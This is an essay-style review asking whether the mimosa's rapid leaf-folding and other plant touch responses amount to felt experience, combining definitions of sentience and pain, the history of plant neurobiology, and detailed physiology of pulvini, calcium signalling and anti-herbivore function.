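# Whether the leaf-closing of the mimosa and other touch responses in plants count as experience

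## What does it mean to ask whether a mimosa feels?

The mimosa, or sensitive plant (*Mimosa pudica*), is a short-lived legume that grows on disturbed ground throughout the tropics. Each leaf has a stalk with a few narrow fingers, and each finger carries two rows of small leaflets. When someone brushes the tip of a finger, the leaflets fold up pair by pair towards its base within seconds. A harder knock also makes the stalk drop. Left alone, the leaf opens again after some minutes. Botanists call this response to touch thigmonasty. The plant has no nerves or muscles. *Calcium-mediated rapid movements defend against herbivorous insects in Mimosa pudica* (Hagihara, Mano and colleagues, 2022) describes how an electrical signal reaches the pulvinus, a swollen joint at the base of the leaflet or stalk, and cells on one side of the joint lose water and shrink.

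People have long described the mimosa's leaf-closing in words for feelings. The plant is also called touch-me-not and shame plant, and *pudica* is Latin for bashful. It is also easy to say that the leaf flinches, since it moves about as fast as a person pulling back a hand and stays shut for a while, as if wary. In a person or a dog, a flinch usually goes with being startled or hurt, so using the word for a mimosa suggests something about what the plant undergoes as well as describing what it does.

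The word "feels" seems to fit a mimosa partly because of how people judge movement. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner report four studies in which participants judged people, animals, robots and animations. Participants more readily attributed a mind to things that moved at about the speed of natural human movement than to things that moved faster or slower. If the same bias applies to plants, people will be more likely to attribute a mind to a mimosa, whose leaves close quickly, than to a bean shoot that takes a day to find its pole, whether or not either plant feels anything.

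### Responding, learning and feeling

"A mimosa feels a touch" can mean that the plant detects the touch and responds to it, which nobody disputes. All living things take in signals from their surroundings and react to them, as Nick (2021) observes in *Intelligence without neurons*, an editorial in *Protoplasma*. But "sense" and "sensitive" also apply where there is no feeling at all, as when a photographer speaks of sensitive film.

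The sentence can also mean that the plant processes information, or learns. Nick's working definition of learning is that the response to a stimulus depends on earlier stimuli. A mimosa would meet this definition if it stopped closing after many harmless knocks for some reason other than exhaustion or a loss of sensitivity. Experiments can settle whether it does, because the claim is about behaviour and mechanism. But something can learn in this sense without feeling. Nick's example is the artificial neural network, which adjusts its responses through training but which he doubts anyone should call aware.

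Finally, the sentence can mean that the plant has experience, so that being touched feels like something to it. Neither detection nor learning entails this. Anyone who cites clever plant behaviour as evidence of experience also needs the premise that only organisms with experience can behave that way, and most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, traces the distinction between reacting and feeling to the seventeenth-century physician Francis Glisson. Glisson introduced "irritability" to explain movements of living things that seemed to require perception, and he thought an unconscious perception lay behind them. In the eighteenth century, the physiologist Albrecht von Haller used the word for reaction without feeling, and defined sensation as a power of consciousness located in the nerves. By these definitions, a mimosa is irritable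 but cannot feel, because it has no nerves. In 1793, Alexander von Humboldt granted that nobody had seen nerves in plants, but he still thought the controversy could not be settled, because there was no sure criterion.

The meaning of these words has continued to shift. In 1908 the botanist Daniel MacDougal wrote in *Scientific American* that the mimosa's activity involved no choice or decision, nor "anything except the most generalized form of consciousness". The historian Sharon Kingsland and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz (2024) took him to mean only the ability to respond to stimuli. In *Matthew 7:3*, a reply from the other camp, Minorsky (2024) accuses them of reading their own view into the text. MacDougal's phrase alone does not settle the dispute.

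A more recent definition has the same weakness. In 2020 the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas and colleagues, who think plants are conscious, described consciousness as the capacity to be aware of the environment and to integrate sensory information for purposeful behaviour. In *Debunking a myth*, their opponents Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) accept this definition only if "aware" means having a felt sensory experience, not just receiving stimuli, and "purposeful" means willed, not just adaptive. Without these conditions, the definition easily fits a mimosa, and a bacterium too, whether or not either feels anything.

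### Experience, sentience, pain and reflex

The usual definition of "experience" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. There is something it is like to taste salt or to have an itch, and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and biologists often call it primary consciousness. Mallatt and colleagues stress that any experience counts, however faint or fleeting, and that the subject need not reflect on it, recognise itself or remember particular past events. So a mimosa could have experience without thinking about the finger that touched it. Both camps agree that their dispute is about this minimal kind of experience.

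"Sentience" is the capacity to have experience, but *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes two ways authors use the word. The wide sense covers any subjective experience, while the narrow sense covers only experiences with valence, meaning those that feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom and comfort. *Neurobiological emergentism* (Feinberg, 2025) argues for the wide sense on the grounds that the word refers to feeling and not all feelings are pleasant or unpleasant.

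A touch could conceivably give a mimosa a bare, neutral sensation, which would make the plant sentient only in the wide sense. The word "flinch" suggests something stronger, a sensation that the plant minds. Most of the moral interest lies in that stronger possibility. Browning and Birch point out that many ethicists treat the capacity for valenced experience as the ground of moral status, and that the term "sentient beings" in animal welfare laws generally refers to beings with this capacity.

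Some authors use the term "sentience" even more loosely. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a paper from January 2026, defines it as the capacity for valenced *responses* and counts bacteria that avoid toxins and move towards nutrients as a basic case. The paper also refers to subjective experience, but the bacteria example does not show that bacteria have it. If moving away from harm is enough for sentience, a great many organisms are sentient, but whether they feel anything is still an open question.

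Nociception and pain differ in a similar way. Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli, and pain is the felt state that may follow. In mammals, nociception starts at nerve endings in the skin, joints and other organs, which convert a cut or a burn into electrical signals that travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain. In the standard definition, which the International Association for the Study of Pain revised in 2020 for the first time since 1979, pain is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. A note to the definition adds that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. Another says that a human or nonhuman animal may be in pain without being able to communicate it, but does not mention plants.

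*Edible insects*, a 2018 review of the ethics of eating insects, cites human cases of nociception without pain and of pain without any activity in the nerve fibres that carry nociceptive signals.

Whether a mimosa has even nociception depends on how strictly the word is defined. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, reserve it for a system of specialised sensory cells and conclude that plants have none. The review on insects uses a looser definition, the capacity to respond to potentially damaging stimuli, which a plant can meet. Even by that definition, leaf-closing at the stroke of a fingertip is a doubtful case because the touch does no harm, unless one counts it as a warning of a bite. Cutting or burning is a closer parallel. Wounds trigger a further, slower electrical signal in plants, the variation potential, which Mallatt and colleagues call the nearest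 functional analogue to an animal's nociceptive signals, though they argue that the resemblance is limited.

A reflex is a quick, stereotyped response to a stimulus, and in animals it can run without the brain. When a person touches a hot pan, circuits in the spinal cord make the hand pull away. Draguhn and colleagues list such withdrawal reflexes among the nonconscious reactions that accompany pain. A burnt person normally has both the reflex and the pain, but the two depend on different parts of the nervous system, and someone who sees only the hand move has observed the reflex and not the pain.

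### Why the leaf-closing is the test case

Plants respond to their surroundings all the time, but few of their responses look like a flinch. Shoots bend towards light and leaves shift with the daily cycle over minutes to hours (Hagihara and Toyota, 2020, *Mechanical Signaling in the Sensitive Plant Mimosa pudica L*), whereas a mimosa folds within seconds. The Venus flytrap and the explosive bunchberry dogwood are among the few other plants that move so fast (*Plant Movement Response to Environmental Mechanical Stimulation Toward Understanding Predator Defense*, 2024).

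The mimosa's movement is striking because it is fast, but its reversibility is just as useful to experimenters. Unlike a root that has permanently changed shape by growing around a stone, a mimosa leaf opens again, so a researcher can touch the same leaf many times and watch whether the response weakens, or expose the plant to an anaesthetic and see whether the response disappears and comes back. The movement is also visible without instruments, which helps explain why observers wrote about it long before anyone could record a plant's electrical signals. According to Parovel's *G. T. Fechner (1848)* (2026), the psychologist Gustav Fechner, who believed that plants have a mental life, remarked in 1848 that the mimosa reacts more slowly the more often it is disturbed.

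Biologists have proposed that leaf-closing startles insects, exposes thorns or makes the leaf look like a smaller meal, and Hagihara and colleagues found that it does protect the plant from insects. *State dependence, personality, and plants*, a 2016 study of how mimosas respond to light levels, points out that folded leaflets also catch less light and so photosynthesise less. None of this bears directly on whether the mimosa feels anything, since pain in animals usually has a protective function, but so do many bodily processes that nobody feels.

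The same leaflets also fold every evening without being touched, which people may call sleep but not a flinch. The folded leaf looks much the same in both cases. People talk of feeling because the leaflets move suddenly straight after a touch, and that is a fairly thin basis for singling out one species. Several of the arguments for plant experience apply equally to other plants. Some proponents hold that every living cell is conscious, and others place a command centre in the root tip. If either were right, a maize seedling would have as good a claim as a mimosa. The mimosa is a test of the narrower question of how far one can infer a felt state from movement.

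### Plant neurobiology and its critics

The present dispute grew out of a movement that called itself plant neurobiology. Its first symposium met in Florence in May 2005, and the Society for Plant Neurobiology was founded the same year. The name caused unease from the start. *Plant Neurobiology Sprouts Anew*, Stokes's report on the meeting for *The Scientist*, quotes the co-organiser František Baluška, who traced the word "neuron" to the Greek for a vegetable fibre and said, "Maybe it's time to steal it back."

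In August 2006, the founding paper, *Plant neurobiology* (Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues, 2006), described a field that would study how plants process information from their environment so as to develop, prosper and reproduce. Eight months later the same journal, *Trends in Plant Science*, printed a protest letter with 36 signatories, *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007). They wrote that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants. They granted that plant cells have action potentials (the brief all-or-nothing voltage changes also found in nerves), voltage-gated ion channels and substances resembling neurotransmitters, but they objected to inferring comparable structures from shared molecular parts. Proponents had likened the cells that pass along auxin, a growth hormone, to chains of neurons; the signatories replied that neurotransmitters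 do not travel from cell to cell over long distances. They urged the field to give up "superficial analogies" and find a more rigorous foundation.

Neither the letter nor the founders' summary of their aims mentions feeling. The original dispute was about anatomy, signalling and whether "neurobiology" was a fair name for the subject.

The society's members voted in May 2009 to rename it the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior, and the society describes the change as an expansion of its view. Van Volkenburgh and Brenner (2024), who co-wrote the 2006 paper, add in *Novel perspectives on plant behavior* that persistent criticism was part of the reason and that the old label survives informally. In *Anaesthetics and plants*, Baluška and Yokawa (2021) deny that anyone ever claimed, as critics supposed, that plants have *true* neurons or synapses. That account is somewhat generous, since Baluška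 was lead author of a 2005 paper entitled "Plant synapses", although the word "true" allows for a looser use of the term.

By 2020 the argument had moved on to experience. Mallatt and colleagues set out to rebut twelve claims made for plant consciousness, and three of the five authors (Michael Blatt, David Robinson and Lincoln Taiz) had signed the 2007 letter. The critics are mostly plant physiologists and cell biologists, joined by neuroscientists such as Andreas Draguhn. On the other side are Baluška, Trewavas and the plant physiologist Stefano Mancuso, along with philosophers such as Paco Calvo of the University of Murcia. Some authors take positions in between. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) attributes emotion to plants but holds that it need not be conscious, which would put it on the unfelt side of Haller's line.

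The exchange has produced more commentary than data. A 2023 debate in the journal *Animal Sentience* was largely about what would count as evidence. When *Protoplasma* returned to the topic, Nick (2025) reported in *Understanding otherness* that four years had brought no new experiments designed to test whether plants are intelligent, and that the two sides were mainly discussing terminology, debate tactics and the history of their dispute. Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin (2024), in *Don't jump the gun quite yet*, agree with their critics that the case needs stronger empirical support. Nick thinks that experiments could test plants for learning or anticipation, but that a plant's subjective side would stay hidden even if it passed. In his view, this is true of any other subject. We infer what others feel from what we feel ourselves, and this gets harder the less they resemble us.

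## What happens when a mimosa is touched or cut?

Biologists can follow most of the physical process that closes a mimosa leaf, from the touch to the folded leaf. The movement takes place in three sets of joints called pulvini. A primary pulvinus joins the leaf stalk to the stem, and secondary pulvini join the leaf's finger-like branches to the other end of the stalk. Each branch has a thin spine, the rachilla, and each leaflet is attached to it by a tertiary pulvinus that may be only 0.2 mm thick. The tertiary pulvini fold the leaflets upwards, and the primary pulvinus lets the whole leaf drop. Hagihara and Toyota note in *Mechanical Signaling in the Sensitive Plant Mimosa pudica L* that both react to touch more readily than the secondary pulvini.

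### How a joint bends

Plant cells lack the machinery that lets muscles shorten and pull, so they push instead, as Mano and Hasebe (2021) explain in *Rapid movements in plants*. A plant cell takes up water until its contents press hard against its stiff wall, and this pressure, called turgor, supports the tissue. In a pulvinus, the joint that moves the leaf, thousands of motor cells surround a central strand of veins that bends easily but hardly stretches. While the leaf is open, the cells on either side of the strand push against each other. When one side goes slack, the other is free to swell, and the joint bends towards the slack side. Botanists call the side that goes slack the extensor half, because its swelling unfolds the leaf, and the opposite side the flexor half. In the primary pulvinus the extensor half is the lower one, so the stalk falls when that half goes slack.

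Early experimenters sliced off the upper half of a primary pulvinus and found that the stalk still moved, which suggested that the lower half moved it alone. Hagihara and Toyota recount that Asprey and Palmer repeated the test in 1955 with the leaf positioned so that its weight had no effect, and found that the joint then needed both halves to move. In *Mechanical and electrical anisotropy in Mimosa pudica pulvini*, Volkov, Foster and colleagues found that the lower part of the joint shrinks and the upper part swells as the stalk falls.

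The motor cells lose water by releasing potassium and chloride ions into the spaces between cells. Water follows by osmosis, moving towards the saltier side. One experimenter confirmed the loss of potassium with a radioactive form of the element. Others measured chloride rising outside the cells at about the moment the joint bent, and found that the extensor cells released more of it than the flexor cells. Several chemicals that interfere with the flow of either ion also stop the movement.

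Science News' *How plant ‘muscles’ fold up a mimosa leaf fast* (2023) describes the fine structure of the cells that fold the leaf, as observed by David Sleboda, a biomechanist at the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues. Stiff fibrils wrap the cells like a corset, so a cell taking in water swells mostly in the direction that folds the leaf. Wrinkles in the tissue let it expand quickly, and very porous patches in the walls look as if they would let water rush through.

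### From the touch to the fold

A mimosa leaf folds one pair of leaflets after another, so the trigger for its motor cells has to travel along the leaf. Researchers had recorded action potentials in mimosas for decades, and they knew that removing calcium from around the cells weakens both the electrical signal and the movement. But they had no way to see the calcium inside a living leaf while the leaf moved.

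Hagihara and colleagues gave mimosas the gene for GCaMP6f, an engineered protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises in the cell. The plants still folded normally. The team filmed calcium and movement together under a fluorescence microscope while electrodes on the spine of a finger recorded the voltage. Touching the tip of a finger with forceps sent one pulse of calcium and one action potential down the spine. The calcium travelled at 5.87 mm per second and the action potential at 5.52, a difference within measurement error. As the pulse passed each pair of leaflets, calcium rose sharply in their pulvini and the leaflets folded. Touching a flower bud or a root also raised the calcium there, but the rise stayed local.

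The team cut leaflets with scissors and filmed them at high speed. Calcium in the joint rose up to 0.15 seconds before the leaflet moved. This is consistent with calcium triggering the movement, but the rise could also have merely accompanied the real trigger. To test this, the team soaked leaves in lanthanum, which blocks the channels that let calcium into cells. In seven treated leaves, neither the calcium rise in the joint nor the folding occurred, while five leaves soaked in water responded as usual.

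Lanthanum does more than block calcium channels. In other organisms it changes the voltage across the cell membrane, and in thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use as a model, it also starves the plant of phosphate. Hagihara and colleagues therefore tried verapamil, which blocks calcium channels in a different way, and two chemicals that bind calcium directly. All of them slowed or stopped the travelling signal, so a side effect of lanthanum is unlikely to explain the result. But the treatments stopped the electrical signal along with the calcium, so they show that the two depend on each other but not which one drives the other.

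Hagihara and Toyota propose the following chain of events in the joint. When the action potential reaches the motor cells, calcium flows in from outside and from a tannin-filled compartment within the cell, which holds calcium before the movement and hardly any afterward. The calcium opens chloride channels, and the loss of chloride shifts the voltage further, which opens potassium channels. As both ions leave, water follows. Experiments support several of these links separately, but nobody has yet observed the whole chain in one cell. The chain does explain why an electrical stimulus can close the leaflets without touch. In a study of electrical stimulation in *Mimosa pudica*, Volkov and colleagues closed the leaflets by applying 1.3 to 1.5 volts, about the voltage of a torch battery, and a charge of 2 to 10 microcoulombs.

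The speeds are easier to picture with a worked example. Take a finger with a spine 30 mm long and twelve pairs of leaflets spaced 2.5 mm apart. After a touch at the tip, the action potential travels at about 5.5 mm per second, so it needs

30 mm ÷ 5.5 mm/s ≈ 5.5 s

to reach the base. It passes a new pair of leaflets about every 0.45 seconds, which is the ripple a person sees. After a cut, the leading wave is slower, about 4.2 mm per second, and takes

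30 mm ÷ 4.2 mm/s ≈ 7.1 s.

A cut in the blade of a leaflet causes a further delay, because the calcium signal moves along a leaflet's vein at only 1.3 mm per second. A wound 4 mm from the spine adds roughly 3 seconds. The 0.15 seconds between the calcium signal and movement is tiny by comparison, so almost all of the delay between a touch at the tip and folding at the base is travelling time. A nerve that conducts at 30 metres per second would cover the same 30 mm in a thousandth of a second.

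Hagihara and colleagues did this work on leaves cut from the plant and stood in tubes of water, and for some tests they used single fingers. The severed parts still carried the signals, and the severed leaves still folded. Engineers have also used a cut piece of mimosa with two pulvini to work the valve of a tiny fluid channel, which it held open for about two minutes. A leaf can therefore fold without the stem, the roots or the other leaves. Even if the root tip contained a command centre, as some proponents of plant experience hold, the movement that makes people think of a flinch could happen without it.

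### Why a touch stays local and a cut does not

A gentle touch folds one finger of the leaf and leaves its neighbours open, because the action potential stops at the secondary pulvinus, the joint at the finger's base. Experimenters have shown this by placing an electrode on each side of the joint. After a harmless stimulus, such as a drop of chilled water, the near electrode picks up an action potential and the far one does not. Within the finger, the signal runs through living cells in the veins, including the tubes that carry sugar. One team confirmed this by measuring through an aphid's feeding tube, which taps the sugar-carrying cells.

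Cutting or burning also produces an action potential, followed by a variation potential. Hagihara and colleagues recorded two peaks in both calcium and voltage travelling along the spine after a leaflet was cut, but only one after a touch. The variation potential can pass the secondary and primary pulvini, so undamaged leaves fold as well.

The signal from a cut gets past the joints, probably because it depends on something that moves in the plant's water. In an early experiment on *Mimosa spegazzinii*, a sensitive relative, Ricca cut through a stem and joined the pieces with a tube of water. The signal crossed the gap, although no living cells bridged it. Stem extract applied to the cut end of a shoot also set off a signal. Ricca concluded that wounded tissue releases a substance that travels to other parts through the xylem, the plant's water-carrying vessels. Snow later confirmed the effect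 in the mimosa. On this account, the voltage change at a distant joint is a local reaction to the chemical's arrival.

Neither the action potential nor the variation potential is fast enough to explain everything people have observed. In 1935 Houwink cut off a finger and saw the primary pulvinus move before either could have reached it. He listed a third kind of signal, rapid and of unknown nature. The leading guess is that damage suddenly releases tension or pressure in the water-filled vessels, and that this disturbance spreads almost at once. When Malone burned part of a leaf, distant leaves changed thickness almost immediately. Some researchers go further and suggest that the pressure wave spreads the wound chemicals and that the electrical signals are only a local response to them. Others think an electrical signal is what travels. Hagihara and colleagues weakened the pressure-wave explanation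 by showing that blocking calcium in the spine also stopped the signal there, but they did not measure water pressure.

Alex Naglich and Philip LeDuc, in *Plant Movement Response to Environmental Mechanical Stimulation Toward Understanding Predator Defense*, filmed how individual leaflets responded to three kinds of disturbance: cutting off a whole finger, poking leaflets with a blunt metal tip, and hitting single leaflets with puffs of air lasting a twentieth of a second. After the cut, the leaflets on the neighbouring finger folded nearly all together, in one filmed case mostly within a second. A signal moving at 4.2 mm per second covers about 4 mm in that time, so the ordinary signals cannot explain the folding. Houwink's unknown signal could explain it, but the snip might also have jolted the leaf and set off its touch-sensitive joints directly.

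At first, the pokes moved only the leaflets they hit. After three pokes in two plants and six in the third, a wave of folding ran along the row. Naglich and LeDuc suggest that repeated poking produced a variation potential without a wound. The simpler reading is that the poking finally produced an ordinary action potential, which Hagihara and colleagues saw run the length of a finger after one touch. Naglich and LeDuc recorded no voltages, so their films don't show which signal caused the wave.

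The puffs of air never set off a wave, even though they folded the struck leaflets further than the first pokes did, so a weaker stimulus is unlikely to explain the difference. The plant may have a separate sensor for bending by wind, or the air may strain the same sensory cells in a way that does not trigger a travelling signal. Either mechanism would keep the plant from folding whole leaves in every breeze. Naglich and LeDuc tested only a few plants, but their films show that the response varies with the stimulus more than a simple flinch would.

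### How the water moves so fast

The account of the joint so far has a gap in it, which is speed. Many legumes fold their leaves at night by moving ions and water, and they take far longer over it. The mimosa folds hundreds of times faster. Mano and Hasebe explain why more ion channels might not be enough. Water has to seep through the tissue from one side of the joint to the other, and the shortest possible time grows with the square of the distance:

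t ∝ L²

A joint twice as thick needs four times as long to move, and the mimosa moves close to the speed limit this sets for a joint of its size. The ions are harder to explain. If osmosis alone empties the motor cells, ions have to leave them at least ten times faster than anyone has measured in plant cells, or than calculations allow for the best-conducting plant channels.

Mano and Hasebe list several possible explanations. The mimosa might have unusually many channels, or unusually good ones. Protein filaments in the cell might contract, or carrier proteins might drag water along with dissolved substances. The cell walls might suddenly loosen. Or water and salts might flow through the fine pores that link neighbouring cells, without crossing a membrane, though nobody knows whether such pores connect the two halves of the joint. Filaments of the protein actin do break up in the extensor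 cells as the joint bends, and drugs that act on actin change how far it bends. So far, the evidence links actin to the entry of calcium, and there is no sign that the filaments pull on anything.

In the conference talk *Biomechanics of fast actuation in Mimosa pudica*, Marthelot goes further and says that the classic picture of water crossing the joint lacks experimental evidence. He proposes that water moves from the motor cells into air cavities next to them. This shorter path would allow faster movement, since the time water takes falls with the square of the distance. His criticism is a little too strong, because researchers have used magnetic resonance imaging to show water shifting from the lower to the upper half of the primary pulvinus. But they saw this after the movement, so the shift need not have caused the bending.

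A 2026 discovery about the Venus flytrap has made the question more open. Biologists had long suspected that water moving across the trap drove its closure. According to Physics World's *Venus flytraps snap shut by rapid cell-wall softening* (2026), a French group cut slits in some traps and clamped others open to remove the spring-like snap, and found that the underlying movement takes about 4 seconds. Water would need more than ten times as long. The group then took moulds of the trap with dental paste before and after closing, which showed that the cells of the outer surface bulged more after the trap had closed. Cells that had lost pressure would have sagged, so the walls must have softened. Plantae's *Fast cell wall softening powers Venus flytrap closure* attributes the study to Ryu and colleagues and calls the change in stiffness the fastest on record in plant cell walls.

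The mimosa may not work the same way as the flytrap. It moves just slowly enough for water flow to drive the movement, and its extensor cells shrink, whereas the flytrap's cells bulge. The botanist Anja Geitmann, commenting on the flytrap work, said she knew of no other system in which cell walls soften so quickly. But wall loosening was already a candidate explanation for the mimosa's movement, and researchers could reasonably look for it by comparing moulds of a pulvinus taken before and after a touch.

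### Reopening

The leaf takes a second or so to fold and, by Marthelot's account, some tens of minutes to open. To reopen it, the motor cells have to take back the ions they lost, against the gradient. Pumps in the cell membrane use energy to push protons out, which draws potassium and chloride back in, and water follows until the cells are firm again. Hagihara and colleagues found that lanthanum, which prevents folding, did not affect opening, so the recovery does not depend on the calcium signal that starts the movement. But calcium still has to leave the cell fluid, and drugs that disable the calcium pumps delay reopening.

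Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of the main pulvinus to find out why it recovers so slowly. The model reproduced published measurements of ion levels, bending and turgor. The speed of recovery depended mainly on how fast water spreads through the tissue, how much of the membrane consists of pores, and how stiff the cells are. A model can match existing data and still get the mechanism wrong, but this one shows that pumps, pores and elastic walls are enough to produce the delay. When a mimosa stays shut "as if wary", its cells are refilling. Refilling uses energy, and the plant loses light in the meantime, which matters for experiments on repeated touching. In *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume*, a field study from Costa Rica, repeated touches appeared to exhaust the main pulvinus mechanically.

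### What the folding is for

Biologists proposed uses for the movement long before anyone tested them, for example that a folded leaf is harder to see against dark ground. Hagihara and colleagues tested the more general idea that the movement is a defence. They placed a normal leaf beside one that could not move, released grasshoppers that had not eaten for about a day, filmed them for three hours and weighed the leaves.

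In the first version of the experiment, lanthanum disabled the leaf's movement. Across 14 pairs, the treated leaves lost 38.0% of their weight and the untreated leaves 18.9%. Grasshoppers spent an average total of 161 minutes on a treated leaf and 75 minutes on an untreated one. But lanthanum might have made the leaves taste better, or at least different, which could also explain these results.

The second version of the experiment avoided this problem by using gene editing instead of treating the leaves. Barrel medic, a relative of clover, needs a gene called *ELP1* to develop pulvini. The team knocked out two matching genes in the mimosa, which produced plants that had no pulvini and could not fold their leaves. Grasshoppers again ate about twice as much of these leaves as of normal ones.

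| Leaf that could not move | Weight lost, still leaf | Weight lost, moving leaf | Time on still leaf | Time on moving leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with lanthanum (14 pairs) | 38.0% | 18.9% | 161 min | 75 min |
| Edited to lack pulvini (12 pairs) | 30.7% | 15.3% | 143 min | 80 min |

Tests with a generalist caterpillar gave similar results. Dividing the average weight lost by the average time shows that grasshoppers ate still and moving leaves at similar rates, about 0.24% and 0.25% of the leaf per minute in the lanthanum test and 0.22% and 0.19% in the test with edited plants. This suggests that moving leaves lost less because the insects spent less time on them. One film shows how leaf movement can drive an insect away. A grasshopper chewed on a leaflet, calcium rose in the pulvini, and the closing leaflets pinched its leg. It shook the leg several times and walked off.

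When the team wounded the edited plants, the electrical signal still ran through the leaf, but the leaf did not fold because it lacked pulvini, the joints that move it. The signal alone did not keep the grasshoppers away, so the protection comes from the movement. The word "flinch" covers both the signal and the movement, but the edited plants have only the signal. Someone who takes the movement as the sign of feeling would have to say that these plants lost that sign along with their pulvini, although the signalling that leads up to it still worked. Someone who takes the electrical signal as the sign should find it equally strong evidence of feeling in an edited leaf that stays still, though few people would be tempted to feel sorry for that leaf.

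The tests are limited as evidence about wild plants. Each pair offered a moving leaf next to a still one, so a disturbed grasshopper had an easier meal within reach. In a patch where every leaf folds, it might wait or return, and the plant would gain less. The insects were also starved, and the leaves stood in water in a plastic box. Hagihara and colleagues want field tests, especially of their suggestion that a touch folds one finger before the first bite while a wound alerts the rest of the plant. The idea is attractive because the response is fast, while a plant's chemical defences take minutes to hours to build up.

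The grasshopper tests don't settle whether folding deters larger animals such as deer and goats, which eat a leaf in one bite. Nobody has tested whether it puts them off by baring the thorns or making the plant look like sticks. Sleboda told Science News in 2023 that he was sceptical of every proposed function, and that his favourite thing about the leaf-closing was that "we don't know why they do it". After the grasshopper tests, that is too pessimistic about insects, but it still seems fair about why this plant evolved such a demanding habit when most of its relatives did not.

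### The missing sensor and channels

Biologists understand the two ends of the electrical signal least. At the start, something has to turn pressure into a voltage. In 2007, researchers described bright red cells on the tertiary pulvinus that seem to do this. When pressed, the cells produce a local voltage change, and fine pores connect them to the motor cells. A later experiment used GsMTx4, which blocks channels that open when a membrane stretches. *A helping hand*, a 2024 review of touch in different species, reports that the blocker weakened the closing when applied to cells near the pulvinus, but not when applied to the pulvinus itself, so stretch-activated channels play a part in sensing touch. Because the blocker only weakened the response, there may be other sensors, and no one has identified the protein responsible in the mimosa. Mano and Hasebe name three families of stretch-sensitive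 channels in other plants that it could belong to.

The signal then has to keep itself going from cell to cell. In an animal nerve, channels that respond to voltage let sodium in and so trigger their neighbours. Land plants do not have these sodium channels, and Mano and Hasebe count finding what replaces them among the biggest problems in the field. In the mimosa, the evidence points to calcium coming in and chloride going out. *A Calcium-Dependent Anion Channel Framework for the Numerical Simulation of Action Potentials* (2026) turns this into equations for the mimosa. Its chloride channels open according to the calcium level in the cell, whereas earlier simulations borrowed from nerve models and let voltage open them. The model makes the calcium hypothesis precise enough to test, but it cannot show that the mimosa has such channels.

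In the Venus flytrap, researchers have matched individual ion channels to phases of the action potential. *The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) describes how their group compared gene activity in young traps, which cannot yet fire action potentials, with that in mature traps, which can. They then put the genes that differed into frog eggs to see what the resulting channels did. A channel related to the glutamate receptors of animals lets calcium in, an anion channel lets chloride out, a potassium channel slows the change in voltage, and a proton pump helps restore the starting voltage.

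Even there, researchers have disagreed about the touch sensor. One laboratory knocked out the leading candidate, FLYC1, and a closely related gene, and found that traps still closed almost normally when their trigger hairs were bent. Masatsugu Toyota's laboratory, which also ran the mimosa experiments, then recorded directly from intact hairs and concluded that FLYC1 is necessary to start the signal.

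*The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding* (2025) describes the genetic basis of the mimosa's leaf movement as still poorly understood, especially how the plant distinguishes touches of different kind, strength and frequency. The lack of a reliable way to alter mimosa genes held back this research until 2014. The plants without pulvini show that gene editing now works in mimosas, so researchers can remove the candidate sensors and channels one at a time and see which loss stops the signal.

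## Are plant electrical signals like nerve signals?

The electrical signal that folds a mimosa leaf is called an action potential, as is the signal in a human nerve, and some plant scientists think the two are alike in much more than name. Paco Calvo and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the phloem, the living tissue that carries sugar around a plant, works as a branched and excitable nervous system. Calvo and Anthony Trewavas wrote in 2020 that plants combine and pass on information through "neuron-like processes". František Baluška and Stefano Mancuso wrote in 2021 that "synaptic-like domains" between plant cells bind the whole plant into a coherent unit capable of cognition.

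If this is right, plants have something close to the organ that experience depends on in animals, and Haller's reason for denying that a mimosa feels, its lack of nerves, is much weaker. Some proponents are more cautious than others. Calvo and colleagues left it to future research whether the phloem is equivalent to "a fairly primitive brain". Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021) say in *Consciousness and cognition in plants* that they are not making a positive argument for plant consciousness, but they expect that understanding how vascular tissue combines information will bring researchers closer to knowing what it is like to be a plant.

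The most detailed replies come from Mallatt and colleagues and from Robinson and Draguhn (2021), in *Plants have neither synapses nor a nervous system*. The two papers are hardly independent, since Robinson and Draguhn are also two of the first paper's five authors. Even if plant signals matched nerve signals perfectly, that would not settle whether plants have experience. Mallatt and colleagues think the roundworm *C. elegans* is not conscious, although it has a nervous system.

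### The ions

Cells power electrical signals with energy they have stored by pumping ions across their membranes. Animal cells pump sodium out and potassium in. According to Mallatt and colleagues, 80 to 90% of the stored energy lies in the resulting concentration differences, and only a small part in the voltage. Plant cells pump out protons, and 50 to 70% of the energy is stored in the voltage.

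A neuron fires by letting sodium in and then potassium out, so it gains about as many ions as it loses, and its water content hardly changes. A plant cell takes in some calcium but loses chloride and potassium, and water leaves with them, as it does from the motor cells of a mimosa's pulvinus. Mallatt and colleagues argue that wherever physiologists have worked out in detail what a plant action potential does, the central mechanism is osmotic. They suspect these signals began as a way to regulate water, since green algae have them too.

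The differences are real, but I doubt that they decide much.

*C. elegans* also lacks voltage-gated sodium channels, yet it has neurons. Even if plant action potentials originated in water regulation, they could have taken on other functions later, and in a mimosa they do carry the trigger for folding from a touched tip to leaflets centimetres away. Mallatt and colleagues make a better argument against the comparison with nerve signals. Travelling electrical signals also occur in animal tissues that process no information, and waves of calcium run through the muscle of blood vessels as it contracts. An action potential is therefore poor evidence of a nervous system, whichever ions carry it.

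### Speed, recovery and code

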